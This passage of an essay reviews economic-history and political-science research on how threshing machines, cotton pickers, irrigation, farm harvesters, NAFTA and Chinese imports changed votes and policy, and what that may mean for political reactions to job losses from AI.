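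That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay because it was hard to work. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers were. Before 1830, clay parishes had about as much unrest as other parishes, similar spending on poor relief and a similar share of farm workers. They had fewer riots once the Swing unrest began.

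The method would fail if people in wheat districts had some other reason to riot in 1830. That year's wet summer and poor harvest could be one, if they hurt wheat growers most.

Without the soil data, the estimate is that each extra machine came with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. With it, the estimate is 6.4 to 6.6. The data contain about 600 machines and 3,000 riots, so the two estimates imply very different things:

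600 × 0.39 ≈ 230 riots, or 8% of the total

600 × 6.4 ≈ 3,800 riots, which is more than took place

Unrecorded machines explain part of this gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them, or 11%. If newspapers missed the same share elsewhere, there were about nine machines for every one recorded, and each machine caused about 0.7 riots. The implied total number of riots is still too high, but the larger estimate has a wide margin of error, and the low end of its range gives about 1,900 riots. The machines were very probably a cause of the unrest, though nobody can say whether they account for a tenth of it or most of it.

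Farmers had been buying the machines in large numbers for about twenty years, so the machines cannot explain why the riots began in 1830. The poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium help to explain the date. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link was about a third as strong as in the other half, probably because men who lost their winter work could look for a job in town. These comparisons are only suggestive because they don't use the soil method, which needs more parishes than each group contains.

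The sequence fits Hall's forecast that a backlash will come only after job losses. Labourers lost winter work first, then revolted in a bad year. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment in 1834 at 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. The average winter rate in their data is 12.8%, so these figures probably measure the rise from summer to winter, but the gap is about two percentage points either way. Hall's threshold is also about two points, but it refers to a national rise, while this is a difference between parishes, measured after the riots.

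Farm labourers had no vote, so they could not switch parties or reward a politician who supported them. Caprettini and Voth cite research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed. The Great Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more property owners but not to labourers.

The rioters may still have slowed the spread of the machines. An earlier working paper by Caprettini and Voth (2017), also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. The version published in 2020 leaves this out, so the result deserves less weight than the rest. If it is right, people without votes used arson to slow the spread of machines that Parliament had not restricted for them.

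### Cotton pickers and federal welfare

Cotton machinery in the American South had a different political effect, because it changed what the landowners wanted from government.

For nearly a century after the Civil War, planters needed large numbers of workers to tend and pick cotton. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten bargain in which workers gave faithful service and planters gave them benefits other than wages. The most valuable was protection from violence, since Black workers in particular had few rights that a court would enforce. The bargain saved planters money because loyal workers needed less supervision and left less often. A federal pension or relief payment would have weakened the bargain by giving workers another source of support.

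Alston and Ferrie (1999), in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, argue that planters therefore used their power in Congress to keep federal welfare away from their workers. The South effectively had one party, so its members of Congress kept their seats for decades and rose by seniority to chair the important committees. According to the historian J. Morgan Kousser, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, planters successfully opposed Social Security coverage for farm workers in the 1930s and managed to cut back the Farm Security Administration in 1943. That agency lent money to poor tenant farmers and sought better contracts for them.

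In 1946 machines picked virtually no American cotton. International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical picker in April 1948. Machines harvested 42% of the South's crop by 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. Alston and Ferrie argue that in the late 1950s and early 1960s planters no longer needed a large and loyal workforce, and so lost their main reason to fight federal welfare.

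In 1964, Southern-dominated committees let through two major welfare bills, the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, according to Ballantyne's *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare*. Ten Southern senators supported the Economic Opportunity Act, the centrepiece of President Johnson's War on Poverty. By then the mechanical cotton picker had been on sale for about 16 years, and many planters still used hand labour for part of the crop.

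Kousser has a strong objection about the dates. Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in stages in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before most planters had a picking machine, and he says Alston and Ferrie never analyse those votes. Planters might have dropped their opposition because they expected to need fewer workers soon. That would make them an early example of people acting on expected change, but nobody has shown that they thought this way.

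Kousser also points out that Southern politics was changing for other reasons. Cities and suburbs were growing, and nearly 40% of Black adults in the South had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. He wants evidence from the papers of members of Congress that machinery changed their minds. Without that evidence, the safest conclusion is that machinery removed one important source of opposition to welfare while other sources were also weakening.

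Economists have long argued about whether machines replaced cotton pickers or the pickers left first for better jobs. Planters tended to say they bought machines because workers were leaving. Peterson and Kislev, in an influential study, attributed 79% of the fall in hand picking to higher factory wages. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, noted that this explanation doesn't fit the pay data. If factories had been drawing pickers away, planters would have had to pay more to keep them. Instead, real pay for picking fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964, about twice as fast as the price of cotton.

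Using better data for 12 states, Grove and Heinicke concluded that falling demand for pickers did more than better jobs elsewhere to end hand picking. Demand fell partly because of machines and partly because the federal government paid farmers to plant less cotton. In 1958 these payments took 4.9 million acres out of production, equal to 29% of the land under cotton two years earlier.

Washington heavily subsidised the mechanisation of cotton, whose growers had powerful allies in Congress. The pickers had almost none, and petitions for money to retrain or relocate them failed. Congress was more generous to other displaced workers. It had passed a general retraining law in 1962, during the automation scare, and it later spent decades helping people who lost jobs to imports.

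The welfare that planters came to accept suited them in other ways. Ballantyne notes that planters and their allies insisted on local control of benefits. In many cases they also denied Black labourers jobs and food to push them out of the region, when Black residents were close to winning political power in plantation counties. Many of the War on Poverty's benefits went to Northern cities, which gave people another reason to leave the South.

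In 1969 eight of the 24 senators from the South (counting Kentucky) voted for a much more generous food stamp programme. But moderates like them also opposed a guaranteed income and supported making aid conditional on taking low-paid work. Cotton planters had lost interest in cheap labour by then, but other Southern employers had not. Compensation therefore became politically possible in forms that left those employers' labour supply intact.

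### Tractors and democracy

If planters opposed welfare because they needed cheap labour, landowners elsewhere may have opposed democracy for the same reason. Labourers who can vote can demand higher wages, schools and land, and landowners can no longer keep them on an estate by force. Political scientists have long treated large landowners as among the most consistent opponents of democracy.

Samuels and Thomson argue that landowners' political interests change when they buy machines. In Malaysia, machines harvested none of the rice in 1970 and more than 80% of it by 1980. Landowners there stopped providing a midday meal and an end-of-harvest feast because they no longer had to keep workers loyal. They also had less use for a government that would help them control labour, even if their views on political equality had not changed. Machines can also make landowners more willing to support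 schools, since someone has to operate and repair the equipment.

Samuels and Thomson tested the idea by comparing each country with itself over time, using tractors per hectare of arable land between 1930 and 2009. An increase of one standard deviation in tractors per hectare went with a rise of about 16 points on a 100-point democracy scale five years later. The rise was about 40% smaller once they allowed for national income and for democracy in neighbouring countries.

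Tractors and elections both spread around the world in the second half of the twentieth century, so the two could have risen together without being connected. When Samuels and Thomson controlled for changes common to all countries in each year, the effect shrank again but held on their main measure of democracy. In their appendix, it was no longer statistically significant on two other measures. They also had no data on what landowners wanted, so they had to use tractors as a proxy for a change in landowners' views. The result gives their theory some support but is far from proof.

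Samuels and Thomson found no sign that countries with more tractors had more equal landholding, so landowners did not lose power simply by losing land. They kept their power but stopped using it against democracy. Samuels and Thomson quote the political scientist Robert Mickey, who wrote that machinery merely "attenuated the ferocity" of Southern planters' opposition to civil rights. A reform becomes more likely to pass when a powerful opponent drops out, even if it gains no new supporters.

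Labourers gained rights this way just as they lost most of their bargaining power, because landowners could now bring in the harvest without them. Such rights are worth less than the lost bargaining power to any group whose influence depends on being able to strike.

### Irrigation and the Republican Great Plains

Over several decades, farmers on the US Great Plains who prospered from new machinery became reliable voters for the party that promised them lower taxes and less regulation.

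Around 1900, farmers on the Great Plains were often poor and in debt, and many supported the Populist Party, which wanted to nationalise the railways. In the 1930s, many relied on President Roosevelt's farm programmes. By the end of the century, the Plains were among the most Republican parts of the country. In *Explaining Rural Conservatism*, Dasgupta and Ramirez (2024) investigated how far new irrigation machinery was responsible for this shift.

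The Ogallala Aquifer is an enormous body of groundwater beneath parts of eight Plains states. Before the Second World War, farmers could not afford to pump enough of it to water crops. Then they adapted petroleum engines to drive deep-well pumps, and in 1952 Frank Zybach patented a long sprinkler arm that rotates around a central well and waters a circular field. Neither invention was much use without groundwater, so counties over the aquifer changed quickly, and much more than nearby counties outside it.

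Dasgupta and Ramirez used difference-in-differences to compare counties over the aquifer with other counties in the same state. They measured how much each county's average Republican vote changed between 1920–1940 and 1980–2000. Among counties within 200 km of the aquifer's edge, the Republican presidential vote rose 9.7 points more in those entirely over the aquifer than in those outside it. The difference was 7.8 points in Senate elections and 6.4 in elections for governor. Among counties within 100 km, the presidential difference was 7.2 points.

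The decade-by-decade figures show that votes changed slowly after the machinery arrived. Each figure is the percentage-point difference between a county entirely over the aquifer and one entirely outside it.

| Decade | Extra farmland irrigated | Extra Republican vote for president |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 1940s | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1950s | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 1960s | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| 1970s | 13.9 | 3.9 |
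| 1980s | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| 1990s | 13.9 | 12.1 |

The differences in the 1930s and 1940s are too small to distinguish from zero. Irrigation had finished spreading by the 1970s, but the Republican advantage tripled over the next two decades. The shift toward Republicans seems to have come as farms grew more valuable and the businesses around them multiplied, rather than when farmers bought pumps.

Sociologists recorded some of this in Haskell County, Kansas, which lies over the aquifer. In 1940 everyone they interviewed, including opponents of the government's farm programme, agreed that it had kept them on the land. By 1965 farms there averaged 1,200 acres. Farmers now credited their success to their own efforts and wanted fewer government controls. In 1993 residents most often complained about rising taxes and the loss of local control. Cattle feedlots and meatpacking plants had followed the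 irrigated corn, and towns depended on them for jobs and tax revenue.

Large farms and their suppliers also organised. The Farm Bureau and similar associations lobbied to protect tax breaks and to link subsidies to output, which sent most of the money to the biggest farms. These farmers disliked regulation but welcomed subsidies. Like ordinary Britons who benefited from computerisation, they moved towards the main party of the right as they prospered, but they were much better organised.

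Few hired workers could object. Many were seasonal Latino laborers with few political rights. Employers also campaigned for laws that weakened unions, and seven of the ten Plains states passed such laws between the 1950s and the 1990s.

Dasgupta and Ramirez argue that small farmers who could not afford the equipment sold up and left, which removed the people most likely to vote for redistribution. This surely happened in many places, but their county figures suggest it cannot be the main reason for the difference in votes. In the 1930s, counties over the aquifer had about 1.1 fewer farms per 1,000 acres than their neighbours, but by the 1990s they had only 0.2 fewer. Farms must therefore have disappeared faster outside the aquifer, where the Republicans gained less. The wealth of the farmers who stayed, and their towns' dependence on them, fit the evidence better.

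Nobody surveyed the same people before and after the pumps arrived, so it is uncertain how many voters changed their minds and how many moved away.

### The California lawsuit over harvesting machines

None of these workers had tried to stop a farm machine by law. In California, some farmworkers' advocates did.

Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California developed a tomato harvester and a tomato tough enough for machine harvesting. California growers had only 25 of the harvesters in 1961. By 1967 they had about 1,000, which harvested roughly 80% of the tomato acreage, and nearly everyone who had picked tomatoes by hand lost the work, according to Samuels and Thomson.

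In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal-aid organisation, sued the university on behalf of a group of farmworkers and the California Agrarian Action Project, which campaigned for small farmers. It argued that the university was spending public money on machines that enriched a few large agricultural businesses at the expense of workers and small farms. One of its claims relied on the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research at state institutions. President Carter's agriculture secretary, Bob Bergland, was sympathetic, and said at about this time that federal money should not pay for machines to replace willing workers.

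In 1987 a county judge ordered the university to set up a procedure to check that its Hatch Act research served the people Congress meant to help, including small farmers. A state appeals court overturned the order in 1989. The university never had to give up its research on harvesting machines.

The advocates chose a sensible target. A grower can buy a harvester without asking anyone, but a public university depends on public money, and government can attach conditions to that money. Opponents of AI now use the same kind of leverage when they ask states to withhold building permits or tax breaks from data centres. But the suit came about twelve years after machines had taken over the tomato harvest, so even a complete victory would have affected only future machines and brought back none of the lost jobs.

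### How long politics took to respond, and who was still there

| Machine | When adoption took off | Who lost | Political response | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machine | About 1810 | Farm labourers | Riots in 1830 | 20 |
| Cotton picker | 1948 | Hand pickers | Southern committees let welfare bills through in 1964 | 16 |
| Pumps and sprinklers | About 1950 | Small farmers without the money to invest | Clear Republican gains from the 1960s | 10 or more |
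| Tomato harvester | 1961 | Hand pickers | Lawsuit in 1979 | 18 |

Historians mostly study machines that caused disputes, so these gaps can't be used to draw conclusions about machines that people accepted without one. The four cases also differ too much for an average gap to be useful. In all four, though, the political response came after adoption was well under way, which counts against the forecast that opposition forms before job losses.

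AI may not follow the same timetable. A company can install new software in weeks, whereas farmers often took decades to replace their equipment. But the political weakness of the people who lost work probably explains the long gaps better than slow adoption does, since the tomato harvester took over in six years and the lawsuit still took another twelve. English labourers could not vote, and officials had long kept most Black Southerners from voting. Many of California's pickers had been Mexican guest workers, who had no vote in American elections either.

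Displaced programmers and insurance clerks are mostly citizens who can vote, and many know how to write to a newspaper or find a lawyer, so they would have less reason than farm labourers to endure their losses quietly for twenty years. The history of farm machinery is therefore better evidence of how employers behave than of how soon office workers will protest.

The farm cases also show how an employer can end a dispute by outlasting its opponents. A displaced picker who moved from Mississippi to Chicago stopped mattering to Mississippi politicians. But she could vote in Chicago, and Kousser lists the growing influence of Black and white liberals in the North among the rival explanations for the welfare state. Machinery may have led some of those voters to move north, although Heinicke estimates that the mechanical cotton picker accounts for at most a quarter of Black migration from the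 South in the 1950s. Many other displaced workers probably stayed nearby and remained poor.

An office worker who loses her job to AI doesn't have to move, so she can still vote in the same district. But if she belonged to a union, she may lose her vote on its contracts and leaders. The remaining members, who kept their jobs, have less reason than she does to demand a ban and more reason to ask for a share of the profits. The union's position on AI could therefore soften over time even if no member changes her mind.

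Many companies resist generous unemployment benefits because people with a decent income can turn down bad jobs. A company that no longer needs those people has less reason to object, as was true of cotton planters once they had machines. If AI replaces large numbers of workers, some business opposition to compensation could fade by itself.

The comparison is limited because the costs would fall differently. Planters could stop paying for their workers' protection and let federal taxpayers take over, whereas AI companies and the businesses that use their products would be the obvious ones to tax for a basic income or a large wage-insurance scheme. They may well stop objecting to such benefits but still object to paying for them.

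## What trade shocks did to votes and laws, and when

Unlike many cotton pickers replaced by machines, American factory workers who lost jobs to imports in the 1990s and 2000s mostly stayed where they lived, and they could vote. Economists have since traced their job losses and votes by county and election, so trade is the best-measured case of displacement. It also includes NAFTA, which Americans debated on national television before most of the job losses had happened.

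### Voters who moved before most of the NAFTA losses

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most tariffs between the United States and Mexico. Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, opposed it when he ran for president in 1992, warning of a "giant sucking sound" of jobs going south, and won 19% of the vote. Bill Clinton avoided a clear position during that campaign, but once in office he pushed for the agreement over the objections of unions that supported his party. In September 1993 his administration released a letter from 283 economists telling Congress that fears of an exodus of jobs had no basis. Congress approved the agreement that November, and it took effect on 1 January 1994.

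*Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2022) measured each county's exposure to competition from Mexico by how much its jobs in 1990 depended on industries that tariffs had protected and in which Mexico was a strong exporter, mainly clothing, textiles, shoes and leather. Employment followed the same path in more and less exposed counties until 1993, then began to fall behind in the more exposed ones. By 2000 the most exposed quarter of counties had lost about 4% to 7% of their jobs relative to the least exposed quarter, or 1.8 to 3.4 jobs for every 100 people of working age. Half of the tariffs on Mexican goods disappeared in the first year, although the economists' letter had also claimed that tariffs would come down too gradually to cause job losses.

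The best evidence on timing comes from a small survey. In 1992 the American National Election Studies asked people whether they wanted new limits on imports to protect American jobs, and it interviewed about 750 of them again in 1994. Both times, respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Between the two interviews, 26.5% moved at least one step towards the Republicans. Those who had wanted import limits in 1992 were 8.3 percentage points more likely to do so than the other respondents.

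By the time of the second interview, the agreement had been in force for less than a year. If the job losses built up evenly from 1994 to 2000, only about a seventh of them had happened. National unemployment also fell from 7.4% in November 1992 to 5.6% in November 1994. If a backlash waits for rising unemployment, as Hall forecasts, there should have been no movement.

Respondents gave their views on imports before Clinton took up the agreement, so they can't have adopted those views to justify leaving his party. The estimate barely changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for views on abortion, immigration, health care and gay people in the military, all of which were political issues in 1994.

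The result still needs some caution because, with 739 people in the analysis, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. Choi and colleagues counted only moves towards the Republicans and didn't control for each person's starting partisanship. Protectionists began as somewhat stronger Democrats, so they had more room to move right, while strong Republicans had none. 1994 was also a good year for Republicans for several reasons. Weekly churchgoers moved almost as much as protectionists, although they were no more likely than other people to want import limits.

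A larger set of surveys, covering nearly 19,000 people from 1986 to 2012 with different people each time, shows the same pattern but dates it less exactly. Up to 1992, people who wanted import limits were about 0.22 points closer to the Democrats on the seven-point scale. After 1992 that gap shrank by 0.18 points and stayed small. Interviewers did not ask the question in 1994, so these surveys show only that the change came between 1992 and 1996.

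I would not read the panel as proof that people act on fear for their own jobs, and neither do Choi and colleagues.

Many people who wanted import limits had safe jobs, and may have left the Democrats because they felt Clinton had betrayed the workers the party claimed to defend. Whatever their reason, they left without waiting for layoffs, which supports the forecast that opposition forms early.

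They also had unusual help, because the dispute centered on one agreement and one vote in Congress, and the president broke with his own supporters over it. More than 38% of registered voters watched at least part of a televised debate between Perot and Vice President Al Gore. Choi and colleagues searched the evening news on the three main networks from 1985 to 2005 and found that 1992 and 1993 were the only years in which all three gave markedly more time to trade and jobs.

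The exposed counties shifted toward Republicans more slowly than protectionist voters did. In the 1980s they had been the most Democratic in the country. The shift began in the mid-1990s, and by 2004 the Republican share of their presidential vote had risen about 5.5 points more than in the least exposed counties. Democrats lost a similar amount, enough to give Republicans a lead of more than ten points in a county that began evenly split. The estimate shrinks after adjusting for the share of residents who had degrees in 1990. Choi and colleagues think this is because people without degrees were more likely to oppose free trade wherever they lived.

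Unlike many cotton pickers, workers displaced by trade didn't move away. Choi and colleagues found no fall in the population of exposed counties and could rule out a fall larger than about 1.5%, so the political reaction could build up in the same places for a decade.

The shift to the Republicans was larger among white people, especially men and those without degrees, and among people who opposed abortion or went to church every week. In the South, white and non-white voters held similar views on trade, but non-white voters shifted much less. Historians of the textile industry offer a plausible explanation. Many white Democrats already agreed with the Republicans on abortion and guns but stayed in their party for economic reasons, such as protection from imports. Once Clinton gave up protection, they had little reason to stay. Black voters who hated the agreement might still have stayed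 because of civil rights.

### Two reactions to imports from China

The next shock was larger but drew much less public argument. Until 2000, Congress reviewed the low tariffs on Chinese goods every year, and not renewing them would have raised the average rate from about 4% to 34%. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent, which made it much safer for companies to move production to China. American factory employment fell 19% by March 2007. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), a think tank, lists more children in poor single-parent households and more deaths from drug overdoses among the shock's effects in exposed regions.

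Che, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, ranked counties by how much tariffs on their industries would have risen if Congress had refused to renew China's low rates. They then used difference-in-differences to compare votes before and after 2000. Relative to the 1990s, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure gave Democratic House candidates 2.2 percentage points more of the vote than a county at the 25th percentile. The gain was 1.5 points in Senate elections, and they found no measurable effect on presidential elections.

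The Democratic gain appeared in 2002, at the first congressional election after the law took effect in December 2001. About two-thirds of the steep fall in factory employment before the Great Recession came between the 2000 and 2002 elections, and national unemployment rose from about 4% to about 6% after a recession. Unlike the NAFTA case, this one fits Hall's sequence of losses followed by a reaction, although the reaction came quickly.

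Che and colleagues think voters were choosing the party more likely to restrict trade. They compared Democrats and Republicans who had narrowly won their seats, since districts with close races tend to be similar whichever party wins. In the early 2000s, the narrowly elected Democrats were much more likely than the Republicans to vote against opening trade. Tom Sawyer of Ohio, a Democrat who had voted to open trade, lost his primary in 2002. The Democratic advantage faded after 2008, as Republicans in the Tea Party movement began opposing trade agreements, and had disappeared by 2016.

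The explanation based on trade policy seems somewhat better than a simpler one, that exposed voters just punished whichever party held the White House. The simpler explanation fits the dates, since George W. Bush was president from 2001 to 2009 and Barack Obama for the next eight years. But those voters could have punished Bush directly in 2004, and exposure made no difference to presidential votes. The estimate is not very robust, however. It disappears without controls for other county characteristics, such as income and education, and the later decline is estimated too imprecisely to date exactly.

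Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found an apparently opposite result in *Importing Political Polarization?*. They used a shift-share design to measure the growth of Chinese imports and followed House elections from 2002 to 2016. Their main estimates compare places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from the most liberal third of donors | 2002–2010 | 35% |
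| Donations from the most conservative third of donors | 2002–2010 | 23% |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | 5.2 points |
| Turnout in House elections | 2002–2010 | 2.6 points |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | 11.8 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | 0.9 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | 1.0 points |

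Several of these estimates, including those for conservative donors and presidential votes, fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting year. Autor and colleagues begin in 2002, when Democrats had already made gains in exposed places. Che and colleagues begin in 1992, so their data cover both the rise and the fall of those gains. When Che and colleagues applied both measures of exposure to the same years, the results were similar.

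Autor and colleagues found that Chinese imports had almost no effect on which party won House seats in 2004, 2006 or 2008. A Republican advantage appeared in 2010, when the growth in imports was largely over, and lasted through 2016. Donations and television audiences had already shifted by 2008. Anyone who judged the political effects of Chinese imports by party control of Congress would therefore have seen little effect for most of a decade.

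Republicans won more seats without winning a larger share of the vote. They seem to have gained in close districts, while Democrats added votes in districts they already held safely. In majority-white counties, trade exposure raised the chance of electing a conservative Republican. In other counties, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 points by 2016, almost entirely by replacing moderate Democrats. Republicans gained overall because there were far more majority-white districts. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way makes chance findings more likely.

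In a related note, they calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and therefore the presidency. Frey and colleagues reached the same conclusion about robots. Both can be right, because the three states were so close that almost any factor that shifted the vote by a point could have decided them.

### What Congress did about it

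Members of Congress responded to trade shocks before voters replaced them. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, studied House votes from 1990 to 2010. Representatives whose districts faced more Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills but, according to Autor and colleagues' summary, did not change their votes on other subjects. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts and about twice as large in competitive ones.

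These votes seem to have protected the representatives who cast them. Up to the 2008 election, representatives from exposed districts were no more likely than others to lose or to face a primary challenger. A representative could therefore satisfy angry constituents with a few votes on trade, without changing position on taxes, welfare or other issues. If members of Congress treat AI the same way, those in both parties may first respond to job losses by changing their votes only on AI bills, with little change in who holds the seats.

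Many rank-and-file Democrats in the House voted against new free-trade agreements in the 2000s, but their leaders joined Republicans in supporting them, and trade kept expanding. Che and colleagues cite research finding that legislators knew a great deal about the likely effects of Chinese competition but gave the harm little weight.

Trade restrictions came much later, and from the White House. In 2016 the candidates of both parties opposed new trade agreements, and Donald Trump proposed a 45% tariff on Chinese goods. In 2018 his administration imposed large tariffs on China under powers that Congress had given presidents long before. This was about 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization and 24 years after NAFTA took effect. The tariffs did not measurably raise employment in the places they protected, but people there became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and 2024.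 Voters may therefore reward a restriction on AI even if it saves no jobs.

### Paying the losers instead

The United States already had a programme for workers hurt by imports. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from the 1960s, a group of at least three workers petitions the Labor Department. If officials agree that they lost their jobs because of trade, each worker can apply for income support, training and help finding work or moving.

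The help promised to workers who lost jobs to NAFTA reached few of them. Choi and colleagues estimate that petitions covered about 5% of the lost jobs, even on generous assumptions. Some people turned to disability insurance, but the extra awards equaled less than a tenth of the jobs lost.

Where the help did arrive, it seems to have softened the reaction. In a 2011 article, the political scientist Yotam Margalit used the programme's records to identify plants that had lost jobs to foreign competition. He found that voters punished the president's party much more for these losses than for other layoffs. Between 2000 and 2004, they punished it less in places where officials had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the money from other differences between those places, such as better-organised workers who knew how to apply.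 Still, it is one of the few direct signs that compensation can reduce the political backlash to displacement, and it conflicts with Gingrich's finding that compensation did little to change the votes of Europeans exposed to automation.

The outcome was different again in Britain before the First World War. German manufacturers took markets from British ones from the 1880s onwards, and a bestselling book of 1896, *Made in Germany*, turned this into a public grievance. In 1903 the politician Joseph Chamberlain began a campaign for tariffs, which the Conservatives gradually adopted. Voters rejected tariffs in the 1906 election, which the Liberals won by a landslide in alliance with the new Labour Party, campaigning largely for free trade and cheap bread. The Liberal government introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and, in 1911, unemployment insurance for trades such as engineering and shipbuilding.

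Foreign competition was only one of many influences on that election, and pensions were not the main issue. But the case shows that a country can respond to a trade shock with compensation instead of restriction. It helped that tariffs would have raised the price of imported food, which took a large part of a working family's wages, and that one of the two main parties had unions as allies and was willing to tax the rich. Americans in 1994 had no comparable choice, because a Democratic president had signed NAFTA with Republican votes and the assistance on offer was small.

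### Lost jobs or lost status?

Some political scientists doubt that lost jobs explain these votes. Diana Mutz argued in a 2018 article that status threat, not economic hardship, explained support for Trump in 2016. She followed the same voters from 2012 to 2016 and found that their views on trade and China predicted who moved towards him, while changes in their personal finances did little to predict it. She took these views as a sign that white Americans and other traditionally dominant groups feared losing their position, at home and in the world.

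The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data that year and argued that they could not separate the two motives and were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much. A man who wants tariffs on China may be worried about his country's rank, his wages or both, and his survey answer doesn't show which.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Mutz looked at whether people's own finances had worsened, while Autor and colleagues looked at what had happened to the places where people lived. A retired machinist with a secure pension loses no income when the local factory closes, but he may see his grandchildren move away and the shops on main street shut. Mutz would count him as economically unharmed, while a county-level study would count his vote as a response to trade.

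Economic loss may also cause the status threat. In *Did Chinese trade competition increase nativism and elect Trump?*, Grossmann interviewed the political scientist James Bisbee, who found that people living near businesses hit by Chinese competition became more hostile to trade. Grossmann concludes that trade shocks also change people's cultural and racial views, so trade could affect elections even if few people vote on trade itself. The NAFTA results fit this mix of economic and cultural causes. The agreement set off a shift toward the Republicans, mostly among people who already agreed with them on social issues.

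People's finances may therefore be a poor guide to who will object to AI. A translator or an illustrator can keep most of her income and still resent that a skill she spent years acquiring is no longer much respected.

### What carries over to AI

Trade shocks concentrated job losses in particular places, such as textile towns, which could give those places influence over House elections far beyond their size. If 43,500 voters switched parties and were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, 100 would switch in each, which would change almost no result. If they were concentrated in ten districts, 4,350 would switch in each, shifting each margin by 8,700 votes. Autor and colleagues note that earlier technological change affected wealthy professional cities as well as factory towns. If AI does the same, the workers it harms would have less influence over individual House seats, though their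 votes would still count in races for governor, senator and president.

The education of the workers AI harms will probably matter as much as where they live. The counties most exposed to NAFTA had the lowest incomes and the fewest college graduates, and the voters who left the Democrats tended to be white people without degrees who were comfortable with Republican positions on other issues. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are graduates, who lean Democratic for reasons unrelated to their jobs. In that respect they resemble the Black Southerners who disliked NAFTA but stayed with the Democrats. They may be more likely to fight over AI inside the party, through primaries like the one that unseated Tom Sawyer, than to leave it.

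Trade also offered a foreign target. A politician could appeal to national pride by promising to restrict trade with Mexico or China. With AI, national pride conflicts with restriction, because the leading companies are American and the usual argument about China is that the United States must build AI faster to stay ahead. Voters who blame foreigners for lost jobs are therefore easier to recruit to support AI development than to restrict it.

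Finally, people knew to ask for tariffs, which are old, easy to explain and quick for a president to impose. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that robots reduced turnout in presidential elections, while Chinese imports did not and even raised turnout in House elections. They trace the difference to people's belief that government can do something about imports but little about machines.

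Politicians may have strengthened that belief. Places with more robots received fewer and cheaper campaign advertisements, and the ones they received were more likely to blame unemployment on trade. Workers who had lost out to machines therefore heard a lot about tariffs and little about robots. Opponents of AI don't yet have a remedy as familiar as a tariff, although the data-centre moratorium is nearly as easy to explain. A moratorium also requires a vote on a particular day, as NAFTA did, which gives people a reason to organise before any jobs are lost.

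## Whether warnings about AI change what people demand

Voters who wanted import limits left the Democrats before NAFTA had cost many jobs, but they had wanted those limits before Clinton took up the agreement. Early opposition to AI may be harder to form, because people who still have their jobs would have to make new demands of governments after hearing that AI may take those jobs.

Survey experiments test a small version of this. Researchers give a warning to a randomly chosen part of their sample, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. The random choice should make the groups otherwise alike, so the warning should explain any difference in their answers. An ordinary poll can't show whether fear of AI changed what people want, because a worker who fears AI and wants higher taxes may have wanted them before she had that fear.

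### Warnings about the economy in general

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist now at Syracuse University, ran three of the earlier experiments. Learning about workplace automation did not make people less opposed to globalisation or more supportive of policies to prepare workers for automation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). This suggests that better information may not stop people blaming trade for jobs lost to machines.

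In March 2024 Zhang and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, tested whether people respond more strongly when the threat is nearer. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten many kinds of work, including that of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, they read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no date. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three forecasts combined made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their policy views.

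Surprisingly, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suspect that readers found it more believable than a forecast of upheaval within two years. If they are right, the experiment is less informative about 2026, when employers cite AI in layoff announcements and a near date is easier to believe.

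The experiment could also have missed a small effect, though its result rules out a large one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people roughly in half, a warned group would have to differ from the control group by about 5 or 6 percentage points before the difference could be told apart from chance.

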